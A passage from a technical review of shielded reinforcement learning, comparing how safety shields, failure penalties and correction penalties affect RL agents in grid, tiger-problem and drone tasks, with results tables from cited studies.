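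If the only reward is a completion bonus, with no discounting and no time limit, these two policies have the same return. A step cost of 1 gives the faster policy an advantage of 30. Without a shield, a large step cost can make a dangerous shortcut or an early failure worthwhile. With a sound shield, it can only make the agent hurry, so the designer can set it more freely. The agent may need this incentive most after training, when it stops exploring and always takes the action with the highest estimated value. It can then loop forever if the estimates are slightly wrong.

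A shield that only avoids bad states can leave the agent stuck. Suppose the maze had another cell that the agent could enter but not leave. An avoid-only shield would let the agent in because the cell isn't a bad state. A reach-avoid shield would block the move because no policy could reach the goal from there. Carr and colleagues use reach-avoid shields for this reason, and warn that avoid-only shields may even block every action.

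### Why the shield never opens a door in the tiger problem

In the tiger problem, the support always contains both doors, because the agent sometimes hears the tiger on the wrong side. After ten sounds in a row from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the right is about 3 in 100 million, but the shield still blocks the right-hand door.

The starting support is therefore not winning, so a reach-avoid shield can't be built. An avoid-only shield permits only listening, so the agent loses 1 per step until the time limit, however large the completion bonus is. For the same reason, a shield would block the two routes in the earlier examples, which fail 10% and 1% of the time.

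Shields based on the support work well when some observations are conclusive. If the agent in the tiger problem always heard correctly, a single sound would reduce the support to one state, and the shield would let it open the door without the tiger. In the Rocks task of Junges and colleagues, the agent can find out for certain whether a rock is dangerous by sampling it from a neighbouring cell. A camera system that can miss an obstacle in any image is more like the agent in the actual tiger problem, because no image rules out an obstacle.

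A designer could remove from the support any state with a probability below 1%. The shield would then permit opening a door once the agent had heard the tiger three more times on one side than on the other, and the agent would meet the tiger in 0.55% of episodes. But this requires the probabilities in the belief, and the shield could no longer guarantee that the agent avoids the tiger.

### Shields that permit a stated risk

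A probabilistic shield permits an action if the probability of failure, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, stays within a limit. Because permitted actions can still carry some risk, the failure penalty again affects which of them is best. The table shows the version of the tiger problem that ends when the agent opens a door, with a shield that permits opening a door if the chance that the tiger is behind it is at most 1%.

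| Penalty P | Best lead without a shield | Chance of the tiger | Best lead with the shield | Chance of the tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15% | 3 | 0.55% |
| 10 | 2 | 3.0% | 3 | 0.55% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.55% | 3 | 0.55% |
| 1000 | 4 | 0.097% | 4 | 0.097% |

When the failure penalty P is below about 53, the agent would open a door too early, and the shield makes it wait. When P is above about 316, the agent waits longer than the shield requires. An agent with no failure penalty takes any permitted risk that improves its return, so a designer who wants fewer failures than the limit allows still has to choose P.

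A limit on each action is not enough when the agent acts many times. If every step carries a 1% risk, the chance of failing within 100 steps is 63%. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the total risk instead, by adding a remaining risk budget to the agent's state. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a budget q(s′) for each state s′ that could follow. The shield requires that

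Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′) ≤ q, and q(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′

where q is the current budget and β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from s′.

Suppose the risk budget is 5%, and an action leads to state A with probability 0.9 and to state B with probability 0.1. The lowest achievable risk is 1% from A and 20% from B. The action's lowest achievable risk is therefore 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, which is within the budget, so the shield permits it. The agent can use the remaining 2.1 percentage points wherever they add most to the return. It could raise the budget in A to 3.3%, or the budget in B to 41%.

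Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total probability of failure never exceeds the initial budget, during or after training. They also prove that, with exact values of β, the shield still permits the best policy within this limit. But an agent can satisfy the limit while taking a large risk in an unlucky case, as the 41% budget in state B shows. Ho and colleagues criticised this behaviour in the rover with two tunnels.

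In tests that included a version of Pac-Man with over 100,000 states and a 1% limit, the shielded agents stayed within their limits throughout training. Agents trained with a Lagrangian method or CPO appeared to learn the constraints but earned much less reward. The shielded agents learned slowly where the safety constraints were very restrictive. For example, in a task with a bridge over lava, they had to find the bridge, while an unshielded agent quickly learned to go straight through the lava.

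### Shields with estimated probabilities

The budget shield requires the transition probabilities that matter for safety, and two methods from 2026 estimate them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample every action in a simulator and compute an interval for each probability. They then build a robust shield using the most dangerous values in these intervals. If 100 trials of an action never led to a trap, a 95% interval for the probability of a trap extends to 3.6%. After 10,000 trials without a trap, it extends to 0.04%. The real intervals are wider because the 95% confidence must hold for all transitions at once.

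With few samples, this shield was so restrictive that agents earned little reward, and in one version of Pac-Man it could not be built. Agents with shields that used the estimated probabilities without intervals often earned more but frequently exceeded the permitted risk. The tests measured safety on 15 episodes for each of three training runs, too few to verify a small risk limit, so the case for the robust shield depends mainly on the proof.

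In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) build a shield without a simulator that can sample every action. The designer supplies the possible transitions, and the method estimates their probabilities while the agent trains, recomputing the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield permits an action if the risk over the next 100 steps can be kept to 5% or less. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

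An early shield, built from little data, blocks many safe actions and so prevents the agent from collecting the data that would correct the shield. The agent therefore ignores the shield on 5% of its steps and picks a random action. In two of the five test tasks, agents that explored only permitted actions missed better routes. Ignoring the shield causes some failures during training, so the method does not suit tasks where a single failure is unacceptable.

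Two of the tasks show how much depends on how far ahead the shield looks. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a higher-reward road that may end in failure. In the gravity task, it collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads: reward | Unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
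| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

The rewards in the table exclude the failure penalty, which all the agents received during training. In the crossroads task, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead or less let the agent take the dangerous road, and the agent took it despite the penalty. Brorholt and colleagues attribute the unshielded agents' failures to the positive rewards, which were more frequent than the penalties and outweighed them. The discount factor of 0.9 probably contributed, because it shrinks a penalty 50 steps away to 0.5% of its size. A designer who relies on the penalty to discourage risks that the shield permits therefore has to make it large enough to offset the delay, just as without a shield.

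The budget, robust and adaptive shields all assume that the agent observes its full state. When the state is hidden, the risk of an action depends on the agent's belief about the state, so a shield would have to compute that belief and the risk from every belief that could follow. Moss and colleagues' planner does something similar with a trained network, but without a guarantee.

### Building a large shield from parts

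Shields that track the support do handle hidden state, but computing the winning region takes too long for large tasks. In their 2025 work on compositional shields, Carr and colleagues divide the task into parts and compute a shield for each. For the eight-by-eight Obstacle grid, the method works as follows:

1. Divide the grid into four quadrants. Add to each quadrant the cells just outside it that the robot could reach in one move, and treat these as places where the robot stops.
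2. Give each quadrant its own specification. The bad states are its traps. The goal is the exit or, if the exit is elsewhere, a border cell that leads towards it.
3. Compute a shield for each quadrant, in parallel if possible.
4. While the robot moves, track the possible cells in each quadrant and permit only the actions that every quadrant's shield permits.

Carr and colleagues prove that the combined shield keeps the agent out of bad states, but they don't prove that the agent can always reach the goal. Combining the shields could leave it with no permitted action. For example, if the robot may be in either of two quadrants, one shield might permit only east while the other permits only west.

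The table compares computation times. A computation timed out after 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. In Refuel, a rover has to cross a grid without running out of energy.

| Task | States | Time for a single shield | States in a part | Time for all parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | timed out | 145 | 1,605 s |
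| Refuel, 10 × 10 | 1,201 | 816 s | 651 | 150 s |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | timed out | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Evade, 10 × 10 | 16,391 | timed out | 7,121 | 1,609 s |
| Intercept, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

Carr and colleagues describe the gain as two orders of magnitude, but it is smaller when measured in states. Where the table gives both sizes, the largest task the new method solved has 1.6 to 5 times as many states as the largest one a single shield could handle. The number of supports grows much faster than the number of states, so the gain in supports can be far larger. The researchers chose the divisions by hand, using 16 parts for Evade and Intercept to cover the positions of both the agent and the other robot. They suggest that a program could instead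 look for regions with few transitions between them.

| | Successful runs during training | Successful runs after training | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 25% | 40% | 3,153 during training, 1,023 after |
| Single shield | 90% | 95% | 0 |
| Shield built from parts | 75% | 95% | 0 |

The violation counts without a shield are probably not new measurements, because they are identical to those in the 2023 paper even though that paper averaged over six tasks instead of four. The shield built from parts was as safe as the single shield, but agents took longer to learn to reach the goal with it.

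In tasks too large for a single shield, agents with the combined shield did much better than unshielded ones. Dividing the task also helped with the sparse reward, because training episodes could start in any part of the grid, including parts near the exit. Learning converged after about 2,000 episodes with these starts, compared with about 3,500 from the usual starting positions.

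## What happens when shields and rewards are tested together?

The 2023 study by Carr and colleagues, which supplied the Obstacle and Evade results mentioned earlier, was the first they knew of to combine a shield with deep reinforcement learning under partial observability. The shield prevented every failure during training and also helped agents finish their tasks. Later experiments confirm both benefits where the agent's observations are informative. With noisier sensors, the same kind of shield blocked almost every action available to the agent.

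### Six tasks and five algorithms

The rewards differ considerably between the six tasks.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Rewards for success | Failure penalty | Step cost | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | Collect a valuable rock and deliver it | 10 for the rock, 10 for delivery | 10 for a dangerous rock | none | 100 |
| Refuel | Cross a grid without a collision or an empty battery | 10 | none | none | 100 |
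| Evade | Reach a door before a faster robot catches it | 10 | none | none | 350 |
| Avoid | Reach the opposite corner past patrolling robots | 1000 | 1000 | 1 | 100 |
| Intercept | Meet a robot before it leaves the grid | 1000 | 1000 | 1 | 100 |
| Obstacle | Reach the exit without entering a trap | 1000 | 1000 | 1 | 100 |

In Refuel and Evade, an agent that fails gets a return of 0, the same as one that runs out of time, so failing only removes its remaining chance of earning 10. The results for these two tasks therefore compare using a shield with using a reward that has no failure penalty, rather than one with a well-chosen penalty.

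Carr and colleagues trained agents with five algorithms. REINFORCE, which adjusts the probabilities of actions after complete episodes, ran for 5000 episodes. DQN, its variant DDQN, PPO and SAC ran for 100,000 steps each. Only SAC had a recurrent memory in the main comparison. The agents received either their latest observation or the belief support. With a shield, an agent that received only the latest observation could still benefit from its history, because the shield tracked the belief support to determine which actions to permit.

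### Violations during and after training

The best-known results of the study are these counts for REINFORCE, averaged over the six tasks:

| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3153 | 1023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Carr and colleagues label these figures as violations per episode, but they also state that an agent can have at most one violation per episode, so the figures must be counts of episodes with a violation. Without a shield, the agent had a violation in 3153 of 5000 training episodes, or 63%. If the counts after training also refer to 5000 episodes, as seems likely, the violation rate fell to about 20%.

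The agents may have achieved part of this improvement by not finishing the task. If the unshielded success rates of 25% and 40% from the 2025 study by Carr and colleagues can be compared with these violation counts, the share of episodes that ended in neither success nor failure rose from about 12% to about 40%.

The theory predicts the zeros for the shielded agents, since the shield's model contained exactly the transitions that could occur. These results confirm that the software worked but don't show how a shield performs when its model is wrong.

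### Why agents learned faster with a shield

In Obstacle, an agent that chose random actions without a shield ended up in a trap about 95% of the time, after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, random actions led to the exit after about 47 steps on average. An untrained agent therefore received the exit reward in most episodes with the shield, compared with about one in 20 without it.

A shield can also save time by blocking dead ends. Carr and colleagues describe an environment with three regions. Region A contains neither a goal nor any danger, region B always leads to the goal, and region C occasionally leads to failure. An untrained agent that picks a region at random enters B in only a third of its episodes. It may be slow to learn to avoid C, because failures there are rare, and A never produces a penalty. A reach-avoid shield blocks A and C from the start, so every episode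 takes place in B.

Blocking unsafe actions worked much better than telling the agent which actions were safe. In one Obstacle experiment, an unshielded agent received its observation, the belief support and a list of the actions that the shield would permit. A shielded agent that received only its observation still did far better. The unshielded agent first had to learn what the list meant, and it had to fail to learn this.

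The belief support helped even when agents had a shield. In Obstacle, shielded REINFORCE agents needed roughly 2000 episodes to learn the task from observations alone, but learned it quickly when they also received the belief support. DQN and DDQN had trouble reaching the best policy even with a shield, possibly because they had too little data to learn to use the belief support.

### Removing the shield

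A designer may want to remove a shield that is more cautious than necessary. Carr and colleagues suggest doing so in tasks where failures are unfortunate but not safety-critical. They trained agents with a shield for 1000 episodes and then either switched it off or applied it with a probability that gradually fell from 1 to 0.

Agents whose shield was suddenly removed did only modestly better than agents that never had one. All 1867 of their violations must have occurred in the 4000 episodes after the removal, a rate of 47%. Agents that never had a shield violated the specification in at least 54% of their last 4000 episodes, a minimum that assumes all of their first 1000 episodes ended in a violation.

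An agent learns nothing about actions that its shield prevents it from taking. Suppose the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to that action's score. Training under the shield has raised the score of a good action to 2, while a mediocre permitted action and a fatal blocked action both still have a score of 0. With the shield, the agent takes the good action 88% of the time and the mediocre one 12% of the time. Without the shield, it takes the fatal action 11% of the time, because no penalty has lowered that action's score.

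Gradual removal lets the agent take a few forbidden actions and learn from the results while the shield still prevents most failures. It led to 27 violations in 4000 episodes, or 0.7%. This is lower than with sudden removal partly because the shield was still active some of the time. Carr and colleagues do not state how quickly they phased it out. The counts after training are easier to compare if the shield was completely off by then, and they were also lower with gradual removal, at 5 violations compared with 502 for sudden removal.

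Five violations in 5000 episodes is a rate of one in a thousand, so the study's summary that agents "remain safe" without the shield is too strong. The failure penalty also matters again as soon as the shield starts to be removed, so a designer who plans to remove it has to choose that penalty as carefully as for an agent that never had a shield.

### The agent that hid in a corner

In the Avoid task, unshielded agents learned to stay in a corner that the patrolling robots could not reach. This gave them a return of −100, the sum of the step costs up to the time limit. The best possible return was 991, for reaching the goal in nine steps.

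Hiding can be the best response to a reward, as the earlier comparison of attempting and waiting showed. An attempt that takes nine steps and succeeds with probability q has an expected return of

1000q − 1000(1 − q) − 9 = 2000q − 1009

This exceeds −100 when q is above about 0.45. Carr and colleagues computed a reach-avoid shield for this task, which is possible only if some policy reaches the goal with certainty and never gets caught. Any safe route that fits within the 100 steps has a return of at least 900. The agent therefore hid because its exploration failed, even though the reward did not make hiding the best policy.

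However, the reward made exploration harder. An untrained agent that succeeds in one attempt out of 20 gets an average return of −909 when it leaves the corner, so it learns to stay there long before it is skilled enough to benefit from leaving.

| Failure penalty | Success rate needed to beat hiding | Return at a 5% success rate | Return lost per percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8% | −54 | 11 |
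| 1000 | 45% | −909 | 20 |

With a penalty of 100, even this beginner would do better by attempting the task. But a skilled agent would then accept more risk, because each percentage point of risk would lower its return by 11 instead of 20. A designer could start training with the smaller penalty and raise it once the agent reaches the goal regularly, much as Leahy and colleagues did.

A shield would remove this conflict between exploration and caution. No robot could catch the agent, so any chance of reaching the goal would make leaving the corner worthwhile.

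### The agent that risked a trap

One unshielded DQN agent in Obstacle walked into a trap after going south twice. Its input was the belief support, which at that point included cells in columns 1 and 2. Going south was a good move from column 1 but could lead to a trap from column 2. Carr and colleagues report the agent's estimated return for each action, both for this support and for one containing only cells in column 2.

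| Possible position | West | South | North | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column 1 or 2 | 733 | 784 | 606 | 687 |
| Column 2 only | 499 | −456 | −417 | 404 |

The agent had learned that going south from column 2 was dangerous. It went south anyway because the estimate for the combined situation was the highest of the four. Even if going south from column 1 were worth the full 1000, the agent would have to be in column 1 at least 85% of the time to average 784. The belief support contains no probabilities, so the agent could learn this proportion only from experience.

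South's advantage over west was 51, equivalent to about 2.5 percentage points of trap risk, so a small error in the estimates was enough to change the choice. The estimates also seem to have been far too low overall. Random actions under the shield reach the exit in about 47 steps, for a return of about 953. If the shield could still guarantee safety from the agent's position, at least one action was worth that much. Going south was then the right choice only if its risk of ending in a trap was below about 2.4%.

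A larger trap penalty could have changed this decision, but it would have made hiding more attractive. With a penalty of 10,000, a 20-step attempt at Obstacle beats safe wandering only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time, compared with 46% with the actual penalty.

### Full observability and denser rewards

To separate the effect of hidden state from that of sparse rewards, Carr and colleagues let agents observe the full state. REINFORCE then quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. The rewards were unchanged, and the penalties were still missing in Refuel and Evade. This supports the view that the agent in Avoid hid because it could not learn a safe route from its limited observations, not because the reward favoured hiding.

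They also trained agents with the distance-based reward and tested them with the original sparse reward. These agents learned faster over the first 1000 episodes than agents trained on the sparse reward, but ended with a lower return. Without a shield, the distance-based reward also seemed to encourage risky exploration. Shielded agents did better than unshielded ones with either reward.

Carr and colleagues do not give the formula for the distance reward, so it is unclear whether the reward changed the best policy, which potential-based shaping would have avoided, or only made that policy harder to learn. Distance to the goal is also a poor guide in some of the tasks. In Refuel, an obstacle lies on the diagonal between the start and the goal, so a reward for getting closer to the goal can lead the rover towards the obstacle. The rover may also have to move away from the goal to recharge.

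### Where the shield made little difference or did harm

The shield barely improved the agent's return in Evade, where it often has nothing to block. The actions it did block usually carried only a very low risk of collision, and unshielded agents that took them rarely collided.

The evaluation method also makes such risks hard to detect, so similar returns don't mean that the two agents were equally safe. Raising the risk of a collision in Evade by one percentage point lowers the expected return by at most 0.1, because the reward for success is 10 and there is no failure penalty. Each evaluation consisted of ten episodes, and a policy that fails in 1% of episodes has about a 90% chance of completing all ten without a failure.

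In Refuel, the shield lowered the return when episodes were very short. The rover's movements are uncertain, so it may need several attempts to reach the goal with enough energy. The shield makes it turn back and recharge just before it could get too far from a charging station. With a limit of about 13 steps, the shielded rover never reached the goal. The unshielded rover kept going and often arrived, though it sometimes ran out of energy.

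The lack of a failure penalty favours the unshielded rover in this comparison. If it arrives 70% of the time, for example, its average return is 7, compared with 0 for the shielded rover. With a penalty above about 23 for an empty battery, its average return would be negative and the shielded rover would do better. The unshielded rover's advantage also faded with longer time limits, which gave the shielded rover time for more attempts. A designer who adds a shield should therefore check that the time limit is long enough for the safe route, which may take longer than the route an unshielded agent would choose.

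### The same kind of shield with noisier sensors

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) tested the belief-support shield on tasks where sensors can misidentify the state. They made the observations in Obstacle noisier and added two tasks. In TaxiNet, an aircraft uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway, and in CartPole, a cart balances a pole.

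They compared the support shield with two probabilistic shields. A single-belief shield computes one belief from estimated sensor error rates and permits an action if it is safe with at least a chosen probability. An interval shield considers every belief consistent with the uncertainty in those error rates and applies the same test to the worst one. The table shows the outcomes of 200 runs with each shield, using thresholds chosen to give few failures. A run is stuck when the shield blocks every action.

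| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Support | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Obstacle | Interval | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |
| Obstacle | Single belief | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| TaxiNet | Support | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| TaxiNet | Interval | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| TaxiNet | Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| CartPole | Support | 1.5% | 0% | 98.5% |
| CartPole | Single belief | 1.5% | 0% | 98.5% |

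The support shield worked well in CartPole, where an observation nearly identifies the state. In TaxiNet, no support was winning, so the shield had no safe action to permit. The same is true of the tiger problem. The support shield also failed in a few runs. A sound shield that starts from a winning support cannot fail, so in those runs the shield was unsound or did not start from a winning support.

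The controller's training may have contributed to the large number of stuck runs. Scarbro and Mangal trained the controller, a DQN agent, without a shield, using a reward of 0.1 for each step survived, 10 for surviving to the time limit and −10 for failing. They added shields only during testing and replaced each blocked action with a random permitted one. The agent had therefore never learned to avoid situations in which a shield would block every action. Agents trained with a shield might get stuck less often, but the study did not test this.

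Surviving to the time limit also counted as success in these tests, so the agent in Obstacle did not have to reach an exit. Its results there show whether it could keep moving safely, not whether it could finish the original task.

The earlier study may also have overstated how much an agent needs a shield in Refuel, one of its original tasks. Scarbro and Mangal report that an agent trained by reinforcement learning could solve the original version almost perfectly without a shield, so they hid more of the task's state to make it harder. Their agent received its last ten observations and actions, while REINFORCE in the earlier study had no memory of its own. Their reward also included a failure penalty, and their learning rate was 0.001 instead of 0.03. They do not say which of these differences mattered.

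### Training under different risk thresholds

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a software library that computes probabilistic shields and connects them to the Gymnasium interface. They tested it on two grid tasks in which the shield has access to the full state, so the results cover how shields and rewards interact but not hidden state. Each result is an average over five training runs.

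In the first task, an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. The reward was 1 for the goal and −1 for the lava. One shield limited each action's risk of eventually leading to the lava to 1%, and the other limited it to 0.1%. This forced the agent to keep a minimum distance. Agents with either shield earned high returns early in training and had only a few accidents. Unshielded agents also reached a reasonable return, but they fell into the lava throughout training.

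An agent that has learned well under this reward may still have accidents. With a discount factor of 0.99, one extra step lowers the value of the goal by about 0.01, while one extra percentage point of lava risk lowers the return by about 0.02. An agent that maximises its return would therefore accept up to half a percentage point of extra risk to save one step. The shield blocks such trades when they exceed its threshold, so the designer does not have to find a lava penalty that does the same.

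In the second task, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The reward was 1 for the goal, −1 for capture and −0.01 for each step. The shield had a threshold of zero and assumed that the opponent would always make the most dangerous move. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoid capture. The unshielded agent had low returns throughout and never learned to avoid the opponent.

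The step cost may have made this worse. Waiting a hundred steps gives the same return as being captured, so if the time limit is longer than that, an agent that cannot find the goal gets a higher return if the opponent catches it immediately.

### Over-cautious shields for several agents

When several agents share a space, an action's safety also depends on what the others do. Two agents next to the same empty cell can each enter it safely only if the other stays out. If the agents cannot communicate, each needs a local shield that permits only actions that are safe with any combination of actions the other shields permit.

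In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) compared two ways of building such shields. The agents had to reach separate targets on a small grid with obstacles. Each saw the cells within a certain distance and the rough direction of its target. The cautious shield used one general rule to keep the agents in safe states, which often forced an agent to stay where it was. The permissive shield used separate rules for each combination of observations, so it could allow more movement.

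The table shows results for agents that chose randomly among the permitted actions. A shield failure means the shield could not find any action that was certain to be safe.

| Agents on a 4 × 4 grid | Viewing distance | Shield | Collisions | Shield failures | All targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
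| 2 | 0 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 0 | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 1 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

Both shields prevented all collisions, but two agents with the cautious shield reached their targets less often than agents with no shield. The permissive shield did much better when the agents could see enough. When they saw little, it often ran out of safe actions. These runs did not end in a collision, but a real system would still need a safe fallback.

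Yang and Yoshida also compared the shields with a collision penalty, using two learning agents on a 3 × 3 grid. The penalty made collisions decline faster during training but did not eliminate them, and agents trained with it reached their targets slightly less often than those trained without it. The permissive shield gave the best results, with no collisions and a high success rate. It worked well during training and when the researchers added it to agents that had already learned to reach their targets. Agents with the cautious shield did only slightly better after training than random agents with the same shield, because agents cannot take a route that their shield blocks, whatever the reward.

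## Should the agent be penalised when the shield intervenes?

An agent behind a sound shield never receives the failure penalty, so it may never learn which of its choices were dangerous. The designer can teach it this with a correction penalty, a negative reward given when the shield blocks or changes the agent's action. How useful this is depends mainly on whether the shield will stay in place after training and whether the agent can predict what the shield will block.

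### What the shield does with an unsafe action

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort shields and similar methods by how they deal with unsafe actions:

- **Masking** removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses.
- **Replacement** lets the agent propose any action and substitutes a safe one if the proposal is unsafe. The substitute can be a random safe action or the output of a backup controller.
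- **Projection** substitutes the safe action closest to the proposal. This requires a measure of distance, such as the difference between two steering angles.

Masking is easy when the agent has a short list of actions, and it leaves nothing to penalise because the agent can't propose anything unsafe. It is much harder for continuous actions such as motor thrusts. Krasowski and colleagues' version works only if the safe actions form a box with the same centre as the full range.

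Projection replaces an unsafe action with the safe action closest to it, but that action is on the edge of the safe set. This often leaves few safe actions at the next step, and a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave almost none.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a form of replacement that gives the agent more influence over which action is executed. The agent submits a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. The shield picks its own action only if every action on the list is unsafe.

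### Which action to credit

Suppose the robot in Obstacle proposes to go south, towards a trap, and the shield sends it east instead. The step cost is 1 and the correction penalty is w. Krasowski and colleagues list four ways to record this step for the learning algorithm.

| Record | Action credited | Reward credited |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | South | −1 |
| Proposed action with penalty | South | −1 − w |
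| Executed action | East | −1 |
| Both | South and, separately, east | −1 − w for south, −1 for east |

If the algorithm credits the proposed action without a penalty, the agent learns that south is as good as east, because both have the same effect. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this is harmless while the shield is active. They keep the shield after training even when they use a penalty, because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions.

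Crediting the executed action suits algorithms such as DQN, which estimate what each action leads to regardless of who chose it. But the estimate for the blocked action, south, then never changes. If all estimates start at zero and the permitted moves are worth −20, south will always look best. Its estimate will also inflate those for neighbouring cells unless the algorithm ignores blocked actions when updating them.

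PPO, by contrast, assumes that the recorded actions came from the agent's current policy. If the agent proposes south 90% of the time, the record will contain far more moves east than the policy would produce. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend crediting executed actions only when the algorithm can learn from another policy's data.

### What the agent has to remember

An agent that acts on its history has to record the executed action in that history, whichever action the learning algorithm credits, because the belief update starts from the action's effect on the state and a blocked action has none.

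Suppose the agent in the four-cell corridor of Kaelbling and colleagues again starts in cell 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability. It proposes east, the shield moves it west instead, and the agent does not observe the goal. Moves west are as unreliable as moves east.

| Action in the history | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East (proposed) | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
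| West (executed) | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |

An agent that records the action it proposed gives cell 1 a probability of 10% when the correct figure is 90%. Nothing alerts it to the mistake, because the same cells are possible whichever action it records.

A recurrent agent trained with PPO can keep the executed and proposed actions separate. The network receives the executed action in its next input, while the learning update uses the proposed one. A designer who adds a shield to existing training code should check this, because code written for unshielded agents stores only one action and may use it for both purposes.

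### When the agent cannot predict the shield

If the agent can predict what the shield will do, a correction penalty of any size leaves the best behaviour unchanged. For example, instead of proposing south and being sent east, the agent can propose east, which has the same effect and no penalty. The agent can't reliably do this when the shield's decision depends on something the agent cannot see.

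Alshiekh and colleagues describe such a shield, which controls the valve of a water tank. The valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. An agent that sees only the water level can't tell whether the valve is free to move. Their convergence argument therefore requires the agent to receive the shield's internal state as an input.

A shield that tracks the possible states of a POMDP has its own memory, which raises the same problem. In Junges and colleagues' maze, the shield blocks a move south while the agent may be in any of cells 6, 7 and 8, which look alike, but permits it once the agent has come down from cell 3 and must be in cell 7.

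An agent without memory can't distinguish these situations. With replacement and no penalty, it can simply propose south in all such cells. The shield turns the first proposal into a move north and lets the later one through. With a correction penalty w and a step cost of 1, proposing south at the start becomes expensive. If the agent proposes south with probability p, its expected loss is

wp + 2(1 − p)/p

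The second term accounts for the steps the agent wastes going back and forth between cells 3 and 7 until it proposes south there. The loss is smallest at p = √(2/w) when w is at least 2. With w = 50, the agent proposes south one time in five and wastes an average of eight steps just above the goal. An agent that remembers its history proposes north first and south later, and never incurs the penalty.

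### What the benchmarks found

Krasowski and colleagues compared the four records on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. On the drone, crediting the proposed action and applying a constant penalty for each correction gave the highest return and the fewest interventions, under both replacement and projection. Crediting the executed action improved results under projection but worsened them under replacement, especially with PPO. Replacement changes the action more than projection does, so the executed action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen.

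Alshiekh and colleagues found less support for a penalty. In one of their grids, a robot had to visit two regions while avoiding an opponent that circled the centre. The agent that submitted three ranked actions per step and was not penalised for corrections learned the best path, while agents that were penalised or proposed only one action per step learned a worse one. In another grid, though, an agent with three ranked actions and a penalty reached the maximum reward, while an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions did not.

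The tasks themselves may explain the difference. The pendulum and the drone have to stay near a balanced position inside the safe region, so a correction usually means that the agent was also doing badly at its task. In the grid with the opponent, a good path may pass close to danger, where the shield often corrects an exploring agent. The penalty can then lead the agent to avoid the whole area before it has learned to cross it without corrections.

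### A drone that relied on its filter

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) varied the size of the correction penalty. They trained PPO agents to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone, along a figure of eight in five seconds. The reward for each step was at most 1 and fell with distance from the track. The maximum return was 250. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the track, so the drone could not follow the whole track without leaving the permitted area.

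A safety filter, as control engineers call a shield of this kind, used a model of the drone to look 20 steps ahead and projected unsafe actions to nearby safe ones. The correction penalty was

α × (size of the correction)²

with α between 0.1 and 100. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents without the filter and with a penalty for each step that violated a limit. The table gives average returns, without any penalties, over five training runs tested from 100 starting points.

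| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

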